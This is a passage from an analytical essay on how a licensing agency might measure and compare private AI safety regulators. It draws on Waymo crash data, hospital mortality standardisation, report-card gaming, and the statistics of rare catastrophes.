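| Users | 10 million | 1 million | 10 per million | 100 per million |
| Conversations or tasks | 200 million | 10 million | 0.5 per million | 10 per million |
| Tokens (pieces of text processed) | 200 billion | 1,000 billion | 0.5 per billion | 0.1 per billion |
| Hours of operation | 2 million | 5 million | 50 per million | 20 per million |

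The agents look 20 times as dangerous per conversation but a fifth as dangerous per token. All these figures are correct. Dividing by users makes sense if the agency cares about the risk to each customer. Dividing by hours makes sense for an agent that could do damage at any moment while running. Tokens seem the worst choice, because a model that gives longer answers lowers its rate without preventing any harm.

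Any of these denominators can also include activity in which the harm could hardly occur. If a client adds a feature that summarises millions of emails, its rate of dangerous medical advice per conversation drops, even though its medical answers are no safer. An agency could instead divide by medical conversations alone, but it would then need a reliable way to sort conversations by subject, and every client would have to use the same one.

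Car crash statistics have a smaller version of this problem. In 2022, people in the United States drove 3.2 trillion miles and had about 5.9 million crashes reported to police, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company that counts each of its vehicles that crashes should compare itself with the crashed-vehicle rate. If an agency used the crash rate instead, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look about 75% worse.

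### Waymo's 271 million miles

Crash data on driverless cars come closest to overcoming all these difficulties. The US road safety regulator requires the cars' operators to report crashes, including minor ones, and the cars' sensors make crashes hard to miss. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had roughly 180 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 at the benchmark rate.

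Waymo builds the benchmark from police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, including only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for crashes not reported to the police. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides their count in police records by 0.68.

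Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would still be 74%, down from 82%. Waymo applies no correction to crashes in which an airbag went off, because nobody has estimated how many of those go unreported, and it also finds 82% fewer of them than for human drivers. The national figure of 32% might be wrong for particular cities, and Waymo gives no margin of error for it, but no plausible figure would erase the difference.

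The comparison excludes freeways and has no separate figure for deaths, because Waymo has not driven enough miles to measure one (deaths are counted among crashes with serious injuries, which are 95% less common). It doesn't adjust for time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. It also omits crashes that a Waymo car may have helped cause without touching anyone, since police data would not list such a car. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims by Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, partly addresses this last problem. It found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims even when compared with recent car models.

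Waymo chose to publish its mileage, and most of its competitors have not. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined 736 crashes involving automated driving and judged only 22% serious enough for a police report (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*), so comparing the raw total with police figures would be misleading. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because they had no mileage for the others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but for the same reason it compares types of crash, not rates. Even outside researchers who do calculate rates may have to accept Waymo's own mileage figures, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) does.

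A licensing agency could fix this by requiring clients to hand over exposure data and having someone check it. Harm from chatbots would still be harder to count than harm from cars, because a company knows when its car has hit something but usually doesn't know when a user has followed its chatbot's bad advice. The agency would also have little to use as a human benchmark, since there is no equivalent of police crash reports for the bad advice people get from friends.

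### Getting closer to the true number

The obvious remedy, compulsory reporting with penalties for omissions, has a discouraging record in US workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many employers to submit injury data each year, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that OSHA received data for only 35% of the workplaces covered in 2016 and 46% in 2018. In 2019 officials identified nearly 220,000 employers who might not have reported. According to GAO, they sent reminder postcards to about 27,000 and cited 255 for failing to report in the roughly 21 months to September 2019. That is about one citation for every 860 employers identified. At that rate, a $1 million fine would cost a company that didn't report less than $1,200 on average. An AI agency could do much better because it would have far fewer companies to watch, but it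 would still need some way to discover incidents that nobody reported.

An agency could look for incidents itself by reviewing random samples of conversation logs, much as Hadfield and Clark suggest auditing random samples of bank transactions. In the earlier example, harm occurs in 0.1% of conversations under Regulator A and 0.05% under Regulator B. If reviewers read 10,000 conversations from each and caught every incident, they would expect to find ten under A and five under B. By chance alone, B would look no better than A about one time in eight. With 100,000 conversations from each, the expected numbers are 100 and 50, and the agency would be very unlikely to misjudge which regulator is better.

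The agency would probably use an AI classifier to flag suspicious conversations rather than have people read all 200,000. If the classifier wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless conversations, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms in A's sample alongside 100 real incidents, so people would have to check what it flagged. The agency would also need to protect users' privacy. Logs also cannot show harm that happened after the conversation ended.

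Capture–recapture needs a second source, but that source can be incomplete. Suppose that user complaints, collected independently, reveal 15% of the true incidents under each regulator. Under A, they reveal 150 incidents, of which 30 are among A's 200 recorded incidents, so the estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 30, or 1,000. Under B, they reveal 75 incidents, of which 45 are among B's 300, so the estimate is 300 × 75 ÷ 45, or 500. Both estimates match the true totals, so the agency can rank the regulators correctly.

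This method works perfectly here only because the example assumes that complaints and the regulator's detections are independent. In practice, users may complain about the same blatant incidents that a regulator's software catches. If 60 rather than 30 of the 150 complaints under A matched its records, the estimate for A would fall to 500 and the two regulators would look equally safe. Boden and Ozonoff could not measure this kind of dependence from two sources without further assumptions. They showed how their estimate changed under different degrees of dependence, and an agency should do the same before revoking a licence.

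The agency can also score a regulator's reporting separately from the harm its clients cause. It could use the same complaints, since A had already recorded 20% of the incidents in them and B had recorded 60%. If a licence required a regulator to have recorded at least half, A would fail and B would pass, whatever their totals. This would reward B for reporting more fully, and the agency could use the estimated totals to judge harm. Where users do not complain, independent repeat inspections, or back-checks, could provide the comparison.

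The speed of reporting is easier to score than its completeness. The template in the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has fields for the date of the incident and the dates when the company detected it, realised it had to report it, and reported it. An agency could use these dates to calculate how long the company took to detect the incident and how long it then took to report it. But the scores would cover only reported incidents, so a regulator could still get full marks if its clients find few of their incidents but report those promptly.

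## Comparing regulators whose clients carry different risks

A private regulator can look bad because of who its clients are, even when harm is counted completely and divided by the right measure of use. A chatbot that advises people on medicines will probably do more harm per conversation than one that helps with homework, however well its regulator oversees it. If a licensing agency ranked regulators by their clients' raw rates of harm, regulators could most easily move up the ranking by turning risky companies away. Those companies would then have to hire whichever regulator cared least about its own record.

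Hospitals have the same problem, since those that accept the sickest patients will have more deaths. Health statisticians therefore compare a hospital's deaths with the number they would expect given how ill its patients were on arrival (its "case mix"). A licensing agency could likewise compare the number of incidents among a regulator's clients with the number it would expect given those clients' risks.

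### The observed-to-expected ratio

The calculation, known as indirect standardisation, has four steps:

1. Sort every client in the market into risk groups, using characteristics such as what the product does and who uses it.
2. Work out the average number of incidents per client in each group, across all regulators.
3. Multiply each average by the number of clients a particular regulator has in that group, and add up the results. This is the number of incidents its clients would have had if they had all matched the average for their group.
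4. Divide the number of incidents they actually had by this expected number.

Suppose low-risk clients average one incident a year and high-risk clients average ten. Two regulators have 100 clients each and are equally good at detecting incidents.

| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clients | 90 | 50 |
| High-risk clients | 10 | 50 |
| Expected incidents | 90 + 100 = 190 | 50 + 500 = 550 |
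| Observed incidents | 209 | 495 |
| Incidents per client | 2.09 | 4.95 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.10 | 0.90 |

B's raw rate is more than twice A's. But B's clients had 10% fewer incidents than expected, while A's had 10% more.

With many risk characteristics, the groups become too small to give reliable averages, so analysts usually fit a statistical model. *Direct risk standardisation* describes the usual method for hospitals. A logistic regression fitted to all the patients estimates each patient's probability of dying, and the sum of those probabilities across a hospital's patients is its expected number of deaths.

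New York State used this method to publish death rates for named heart surgeons in the early 1990s. *League Tables and Their Limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) reproduces some of the figures. One surgeon lost 3.3% of his bypass patients and another lost 2.5%. The first had much sicker patients, so his predicted death rate was 4.1%, against 2.2% for the second. The state divided each surgeon's actual rate by his predicted rate and multiplied the result by the statewide rate of 2.99%. This gave adjusted rates of 2.4% for the first surgeon and 3.4% for the second, reversing their order.

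### Comparing one ratio with another

B's ratio compares B with the average regulator on the kinds of clients B has. It doesn't compare B with A, and the figures in the table don't prove that B is better.

To see why, suppose that under both regulators low-risk clients average 1.375 incidents and high-risk clients average 8.525. A's low-risk clients would then have about 124 incidents and its high-risk clients about 85, for a total of 209. B's would have about 69 and 426, for a total of 495. These totals match the table, so the two regulators could be getting the same results with each kind of client, worse than average with low-risk clients and better than average with high-risk ones. B's ratio would be lower only because it has more high-risk clients.

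*Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios* describes the same effect, a form of Simpson's paradox, in hospital units for very premature babies. Two units can have the same death rate at every level of risk and still have different standardised mortality ratios. In five pairs of units, the ratios differed by more than 20% even though each pair scored above 0.9 on an index of how similar their patients were.

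An agency that wants to rank regulators should therefore compare them within each risk group. It could also use direct standardisation, which applies each regulator's group averages to one standard set of clients. But this needs enough clients in each group, and A has only ten high-risk ones. The ordinary ratio is more defensible for deciding whether a regulator has met a minimum standard with the clients it has.

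### How much of a ratio is luck

Even if A were exactly average, it would have 209 or more incidents about one year in 11. B's result is harder to attribute to luck, since an average regulator with B's clients would have 495 or fewer only about one year in 100.

A funnel plot shows this for many regulators at once. Its horizontal axis is the expected number of incidents, E, and its vertical axis is the ratio. Around the average ratio of 1, the analyst draws limits at roughly 1 ± 1.96/√E, which should contain about 95% of average regulators. The limits get closer together as E grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. A is inside its limits of 0.86 to 1.14, while B is just below its limits of 0.92 to 1.08. The statistician David Spiegelhalter recommended the method in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004).

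League tables don't account for size, so small organisations, whose results vary more by chance, tend to crowd both ends. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* (Tu and Gilthorpe, 2007) examined a guide to 152 English hospital trusts. Of the 20 trusts the guide listed as best or worst for mortality, 13 came from the 69 smallest and none from the 27 largest. But many trusts fell outside even the 99% limits for chance variation, so luck was not the whole explanation. The worst ten included Mid Staffordshire, where a public inquiry later found appalling neglect of patients.

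Real ratios usually vary more than chance predicts, partly because no adjustment captures every difference in risk. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a software guide, compares lengths of stay at 54 Arizona hospitals. At first 25 hospitals were outside the 99% limits, but only nine were after the analyst widened the limits to allow for the extra variation. The guide advises checking those nine for data errors and missing risk factors before suspecting their care. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions* explains that when adjustment is imperfect, more data narrows the funnel only up to a point, after which its sides are nearly parallel.

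The agency can also allow for luck through shrinkage, which pulls every ratio towards the average, and pulls hardest where there is least data. Shrinkage relies on a hierarchical model, which treats the regulators as members of one broadly similar population. Suppose regulators' true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.2. In a common version of the model, the agency would add 25 (1 ÷ 0.2²) to both the observed and the expected number of incidents. A regulator with 15 incidents against an expected ten has a raw ratio of 1.5, which shrinks to 40 ÷ 35, or 1.14. One with 600 against an expected 400 has the same raw ratio, but it shrinks only to 1.47.

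Goldstein and Spiegelhalter applied shrinkage to 17 of the New York surgeons. Three differed clearly from the state average before shrinkage, and only one did afterwards. Ranks were even less reliable. In one year, 46% of the state's surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other, which Goldstein and Spiegelhalter think is inevitable when people perform about equally well. They found a similar problem with English schools. Even after adjusting for pupils' earlier exam results, they could not tell apart about two-thirds of pairs of schools. They would use such rankings to choose institutions for closer study, not as definitive judgments.

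This kind of caution is risky with safety regulators, because a small, bad regulator can easily look average. Suppose a regulator's clients would have four incidents a year under average oversight, but have eight on average because its oversight is poor. If the agency acts only when there are nine or more in a year, it will wrongly suspect an average regulator about one year in 50 and miss the bad one about six years in ten. It therefore seems reasonable for the agency to start an investigation on weaker evidence than it would need to revoke a licence.

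### What hospitals did when someone scored them

Even with a large sample, whether a regulator looks better or worse than expected can depend on how the agency adjusts for risk. *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates* (Shahian et al., 2010) describes a test in which Massachusetts gave four vendors the same records of 2.5 million hospital discharges and asked each to calculate the hospitals' expected deaths. The vendors had different rules about which patients to count, and used between 28% and 95% of the discharges. For 2006, one method put 28 hospitals above their expected mortality, 12 of which were below it according to at least one other method.

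A licensing agency could avoid open contradictions by choosing one method in advance and applying it to every regulator, though the method might still be wrong. Shahian, Iezzoni and Meyer (2012) suggest, as one alternative, looking only at conditions where deaths are clearly linked to the quality of care, there are enough cases, and the risk adjustment is adequate. The licensing agency could similarly calculate separate ratios for dangerous medical advice and for fraud, instead of a single ratio for all harm.

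Scoring can also change which patients get treated. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied the "report cards" on heart bypass surgery that New York and Pennsylvania introduced in the early 1990s. The illness of bypass patients, measured by their hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year, fell by 4% to 5% compared with other states. Surgeons seem to have been choosing healthier patients, because there was no such fall among heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily select because they arrive as emergencies.

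The report cards had serious consequences for sicker heart attack patients, meaning those who had been in hospital the year before. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was weaker. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had bypass surgery, the report cards appeared to improve health, as earlier research had found. One earlier study, summarised in California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*, found that New York's results improved significantly faster than the national average. Results among surgery patients could improve while sicker patients did worse if surgeons were avoiding the patients most likely to die.

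New York's report cards adjusted for risk, but doctors know things about their patients that aren't in the database. A private regulator that has seen a company's internal tests would have the same advantage over the licensing agency, and could pick clients that are safer than the agency's data indicate. Dranove and colleagues add that weak providers have more reason to prefer easy cases, because their results on those cases are almost as good as anyone's. *Publication of mortality data affects angioplasty rates* (Robeznieks, 2005) reports that almost 80% of the New York cardiologists who answered a survey agreed that published death rates had influenced their decisions about high-risk patients.

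Report cards may have improved how heart attack patients were matched to hospitals, since teaching hospitals in the two states treated sicker patients after the cards appeared. A market for AI oversight would also benefit if the riskiest companies went to specialist regulators, but those specialists would need to trust that their results would be properly adjusted for their clients' risk.

A hospital can also improve its ratio by making its patients look sicker on paper, which is called upcoding. The share of New York bypass patients with reported congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991, according to figures from Green and Wintfeld cited by Goldstein and Spiegelhalter. Some of that increase may have come from more careful recording of real illness. If Regulator A in the earlier example reclassified just three of its 90 low-risk clients as high-risk, its expected number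 would rise from 190 to 217 and its ratio would fall from 1.10 to 0.96. The agency should therefore assign the risk groups itself, or at least audit them.

The nearest thing to a comparison of private regulators comes from hospital accreditation. American hospitals can choose which private accreditor inspects them. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission with those accredited by a rival, DNV, on 24 outcomes. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, in The Joint Commission's favour. Even if the accreditors were equally good, 24 independent tests would produce at least one such difference about 70% of the time. The accreditors may be equivalent, or their effects may be too small to detect among the other differences between hospitals.

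Accreditation itself may still improve patient outcomes. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of earlier research, found 15 studies that reported better outcomes and five that found no benefit. But some of the most favourable evidence comes from comparing hospitals that complied closely with accreditation standards with less compliant ones, and well-run hospitals would probably comply more closely and have lower death rates even if accreditation had no effect.

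### One regulator with one client

Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so a private regulator of these companies might have only one or two clients. If it has one, the agency cannot tell how much of an outcome is due to the regulator and how much is due to the client.

Suppose a regulator's client has 20% more incidents than expected for its risk group. The regulator may be average and the client 20% more dangerous than its group. Or the regulator may be good, preventing a fifth of all incidents, and the client 50% more dangerous (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). Another ten years of data on the same pair would make the estimate of 1.2 more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

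Adding a second client helps a little. If clients' ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3 for reasons unrelated to oversight, the average of two clients' ratios has a standard deviation of 0.21, however many incidents the agency counts. With 100 clients it would be 0.03. The agency needs more clients than there are at the frontier of AI development.

The expected number is also unreliable in such a small group. If three developers have ten incidents each and a fourth has 20, the average is 12.5, and the fourth developer's ratio is only 1.6 because its own incidents raise the average. The agency could leave each developer out of its own comparison, which would make the ratio 2.0, but it would then be relying on only three companies. The agency would have no comparison for a developer whose model could do something that no other model can.

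### Adjusting away the regulator's work

Surgeons don't control how old their heart patients are, so it is fair to adjust their results for age. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter distinguish patient characteristics like age from hospital characteristics, such as staffing and procedures. Adjusting for hospital characteristics may help explain why a hospital's results are good or bad, but it would also excuse the hospital for having too few nurses.

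A regulator is supposed to influence many of its clients' risk characteristics. Suppose it makes a client install a filter that cuts the client's incidents from ten to five. If the agency's model includes the filter as a risk characteristic, the expected number of incidents also falls to five. The ratio of actual to expected incidents is then 1.0, and the regulator gets no credit. The agency should therefore leave safeguards out of the adjustment.

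Capability is harder to adjust for. A model that can write working code to attack a computer network is riskier than one that can't, and a regulator shouldn't look bad for overseeing it. But the client chose to build that capability, and its regulator may have had a say. If a regulator has ten high-risk clients, each expected to have ten incidents, and persuades five of them to withdraw a dangerous feature, those five become low-risk, with one expected incident each. Total incidents fall from 100 to 55. The ratio of actual to expected incidents is then 1.0 if the agency reclassifies the five, because the expected number also falls to 55, but 0.55 if it keeps them in their original group.

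Fixing each client's risk group at sign-up would preserve the credit for that work, but it would also count against the regulator whenever a client launched a more powerful product, even a lawful and useful one. AI products also change so quickly that a classification could be out of date within months. The agency could calculate the ratio both ways and treat a regulator as failing only if it does badly on both. If the two results differ widely, the agency should probably look more closely at what the regulator's clients have been launching.

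### Switching, random assignment and timing

When a client moves from one regulator to another, the agency can compare the same company under both. Hadfield and Clark want switching to be easy, which would help produce this evidence. The comparison controls for the client's permanent risks, but companies don't switch at random times. A company that averages ten incidents a year might leave its regulator after an unlucky year with 15. If it then goes back to ten, the new regulator will seem to have cut incidents by a third.

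Comparing clients that switch in each direction helps separate a regulator's effect from chance. If regulator B is better than regulator A, clients that move from A to B should improve and clients that move from B to A should get worse. If both groups improve, they probably switched after bad luck. The old regulator's safeguards may also still be protecting a client long after it has left, which complicates the comparison. With a handful of frontier developers, the agency might see only one switch every few years and learn very little from it.

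Random assignment would keep clients' choices from skewing the comparison. It conflicts with letting clients choose their regulators, but an agency could reduce the conflict by having each client name two acceptable regulators and picking one at random. This could work well for the many companies that use AI in hiring or lending. If 200 such clients were split evenly between two regulators, and their individual ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, including chance variation, the agency would detect a difference of 0.12 between the regulators about four times in five. Random assignment would not work for four frontier developers, because a random split into two pairs would put the two most dangerous companies with the same regulator one time in three.

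A before-and-after comparison needs a group that the change didn't affect, as Dranove and colleagues had in the other states. Suppose a regulator introduces a new rule in March and its clients' incidents fall by 20% over the next six months. If incidents among other regulators' clients fell by 15%, most of the improvement probably had another cause. The agency would also have to check that the rule hadn't changed how well clients detect incidents. Frontier developers may release several models in a year, so the products in use before and after the rule may differ.

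For a regulator with a single client, the most promising comparison is probably between groups of that client's users. The regulator could apply a new safeguard to a random half of the users for a month and compare the two halves. Even one company has millions of users, so the experiment could measure the safeguard's effect precisely. It would not evaluate the rest of the regulator's work, such as whether it should have allowed the product to launch. The harm also has to be common enough to count and mild enough that leaving half the users without the safeguard is acceptable, so protections against biological weapons can't be tested this way.

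## Why rare catastrophes cannot separate a strict regulator from a lax one

Harm such as an engineered pandemic is too rare and too severe for such experiments. An agency that wants to judge results can only count catastrophes, and a year without one is only weak evidence that a regulator is careful. The agency would need centuries of such years to tell a careful regulator from a lax one.

Suppose that in any year, a lax regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance. The public should care a great deal about this difference, because a country with ten lax regulators could expect a catastrophe about once a decade, and a country with ten strict ones about once a century. The licensing agency is evaluating one of these regulators and initially thinks it equally likely to be lax or strict.

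### What twenty quiet years are worth

To weigh a regulator's record, the agency should ask how often each kind of regulator would produce it. If strict regulators produced a record twice as often as lax ones, seeing that record would double the odds that the regulator is strict. Statisticians call this factor, here two, the likelihood ratio. The power of the agency's rule is the chance that it catches a lax regulator.

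If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p, and what happens in one year doesn't affect the next, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n. Over 20 years, that chance is 82% for the lax regulator and 98% for the strict one. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.82, or 1.2, so after 20 years without a catastrophe, the agency's odds that the regulator is strict move from even to 1.2 to 1, a rise in probability from 50% to 55%.

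| Years without a catastrophe | Chance if lax | Chance if strict | Odds that the regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% | 1.05 to 1 |
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 331 | 4% | 72% | 20 to 1 |

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is almost exactly e^(−np), the Poisson model's probability of no events. The likelihood ratio is then about e^(nd), where d is the difference between the two yearly risks, here 0.9 percentage points. Because the ratio depends on this difference, being ten times as safe as the lax regulator does little to distinguish the strict one. Even if the strict regulator cut its clients' risk to zero, twenty years without a catastrophe would move the odds only to 1.22 to 1.

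The agency's natural rule is to revoke a licence after a catastrophe and otherwise renew it. Over 20 years, this rule catches 18 of every 100 lax regulators (a power of 18%) and wrongly punishes two of every 100 strict ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the agency judges 58% of regulators correctly, compared with 50% if it tossed a coin, and no other rule based on the same record would be more accurate. To reach the 80% power that researchers often plan for in a study, the agency would need 160 years, and by then a strict regulator would have a 15% chance of having had a catastrophe too.

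Ordinary incidents are frequent enough to distinguish the two regulators. Suppose the strict regulator's clients average 200 a year and the lax regulator's average 300, a much smaller relative difference than in their catastrophe rates. If the agency sets the dividing line at 250 incidents a year, it will mistake the lax regulator for the strict one about one year in 700, and make the opposite mistake even less often. A year with exactly 200 incidents would favor the strict regulator by a likelihood ratio of more than 100 million to 1.

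Real crash data show the same contrast. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a gap far too large to be luck. Waymo also reports 100% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, but this is very weak evidence that its cars are safer. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles Waymo's cars had driven there by June 2026, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

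### The rule of three

Instead of comparing two kinds of regulator, the agency could set a limit, such as a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and ask each regulator to prove that it is below it. A regulator exactly at the limit has an e^(−0.001n) chance of going n years without a catastrophe. This chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 years, so the agency would need to see that many years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that a regulator is below the limit. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Dividing 3 by the limit gives the amount of activity that must be observed without an event to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below the limit.

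Car engineers use the same formula. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, sets the shortest acceptable test drive at −ln(α) divided by the target rate, where α is the accepted risk of passing an unsafe system. With α at 5%, −ln(α) is 3.0. If the hazardous behaviour occurs during the test, the developer can't make up for it by driving further, because extending a test after a failure raises the risk of passing an unsafe system above 5%. If the failure is serious enough, the developer has to change the system and restart the test.

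The rule is hard for even good regulators to satisfy. The strict regulator in the example has a yearly risk of exactly 0.1%, so it has only a 5% chance of going 3,000 years without a catastrophe. To have a good chance of passing (74%), a regulator would need to be ten times safer than the limit it was trying to prove. Twenty quiet years, a normal career's worth of evidence, show with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 14%, which is far above even the lax regulator's 1%.

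### After one catastrophe

A catastrophe is much more informative than a quiet year. The lax regulator's clients are ten times as likely to cause one, so a catastrophe in the first year raises the odds that the regulator is lax from even to 10 to 1. That may well justify revoking the licence. But if the agency did so after every catastrophe, about one in 11 of the regulators that lost their licences would be strict but unlucky. If strict regulators outnumbered lax ones by three to one, the share would be three in 13. An investigation into the causes could reduce these errors by showing whether the regulator had ignored warnings or had done everything that could be expected of it.

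The larger problem is the delay. A lax regulator has an even chance of operating for 69 years before its clients cause a catastrophe. The agency gets good evidence only after the harm it was supposed to prevent has happened, and revoking the regulator's licence does not compensate the victims.

The threat of revocation would also do little to deter laxity before a catastrophe. Going from strict to lax raises a regulator's yearly chance of a catastrophe, and so of losing its licence, by 0.9 percentage points. For the $50 million licence in the earlier deterrence calculation, that is an expected loss of $450,000 a year, far less than the $5 million the regulator gained by being lax.

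### What engineers found about planes and cars

Engineers faced this problem before anyone proposed AI regulators, because aviation authorities wanted flight computers to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. That target is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, it still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and the computer is only one of many critical systems on board.

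In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a life-critical flight computer. They assumed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. An engineer running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

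Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could test a program, fix each fault they found, and predict its eventual reliability from the rate of improvement. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. Extending that trend, Butler and Finelli estimated that the program would need 23 bugs removed to become reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures show up first, so each later one takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

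Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure shrinks from over a million years to 16 days. An AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, but somebody still has to judge whether each answer was dangerous, and the test inputs have to resemble what real attackers would try. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the testing equipment itself could be trusted. They thought their basic message still held, though they denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers could prove.

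Littlewood and Strigini's best-known result is that a system known only to have run for some period without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. In general, after a time t₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further time t is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). An agency that knew only that twenty years had passed without a catastrophe would have to put the chance of one in the next year at 1 in 21, or nearly 5%, which is about five times the risk under the lax regulator.

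An agency would know something about a regulator before licensing it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor argues that the realistic question is how much a good record adds to people's existing confidence, because nobody builds a car without taking precautions first. When catastrophes are rare, a good record adds very little. If the agency's initial review left it 90% sure that a regulator was strict, twenty years without a catastrophe would make it about 92% sure. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion about software. In their example, someone who believes after a thousand hours of testing that a system will typically run for a million hours must have more or less believed it before the testing began.

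### The miles that prove a car is safe

The calculation is less hopeless for cars, because people drive so much. Americans died at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were at least as safe. These are some of their answers, all at 95% confidence:

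| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than human drivers', if it has none at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Its rate to within 20%, if it matches human drivers' | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| It is 20% better than human drivers (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three. The last row is much larger because a small improvement is hard to tell from luck. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also give five billion miles for showing a 20% improvement, but a test of that length would have only 50% power.

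*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like these rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated differently, and it makes little difference to the 11 billion, over which they would expect almost 100 deaths. It matters for a fleet that is much safer than human drivers. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, their formula gives about 177 million miles, which is too low because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

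When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. They estimated that a fleet of 100 cars running day and night would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Google's project became Waymo, whose 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026 fall just short of the smallest figure for deaths. Waymo (2026) reported a total of a little over 220 million as of March, so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace it would reach 11 billion in about 55 years, and sooner if it keeps growing. According to another message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

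Greater exposure can make it easier to tell a strict regulator from a lax one, but only if society tolerates the harm in the meantime. More than 32,000 people died on American roads in 2013, and a fleet of driverless cars can keep operating after a fatal crash while its record builds up. No agency would allow several engineered pandemics to find out which AI regulator was better.

### Systems that change and fail together

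All these calculations assume that the risk stays the same while the record builds up. Butler and Finelli warn that a system whose failure rate changes needs even more testing, because the engineer has to estimate the rate at each point in time. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in the repaired system except to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

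Software for driverless cars already changes too fast for deaths to show how safe each version is. Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 cover three software versions, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, which estimates that the cars drove about 116 million miles in that time. If each version drove a third of those miles, it would have had about 200 reported crashes, enough to study. But even at the national death rate for human drivers, it would have had only 0.4 deaths on average, and most likely none before the next version replaced it. Waymo combines the data from all its versions because dividing it would weaken the statistics. This is reasonable for estimating the benefit of the whole programme so far, but it cannot show that the newest version is as safe as the earlier ones.

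AI developers may replace their models several times a year, and the new ones can do things that the old ones couldn't. To collect 330 regulator-years without a catastrophe on a generation of models that lasted six months, the agency would need 660 regulators, all using the same methods. Evidence from earlier models still has some value, because the agency is judging the regulator, whose habits can outlast any one model, but that evidence loses relevance over time. If it lost 20% of its remaining value each year, a record without catastrophes could never be worth more than five fresh years, however long it grew. Five years would move even odds that the regulator is strict to 1.05 to 1.

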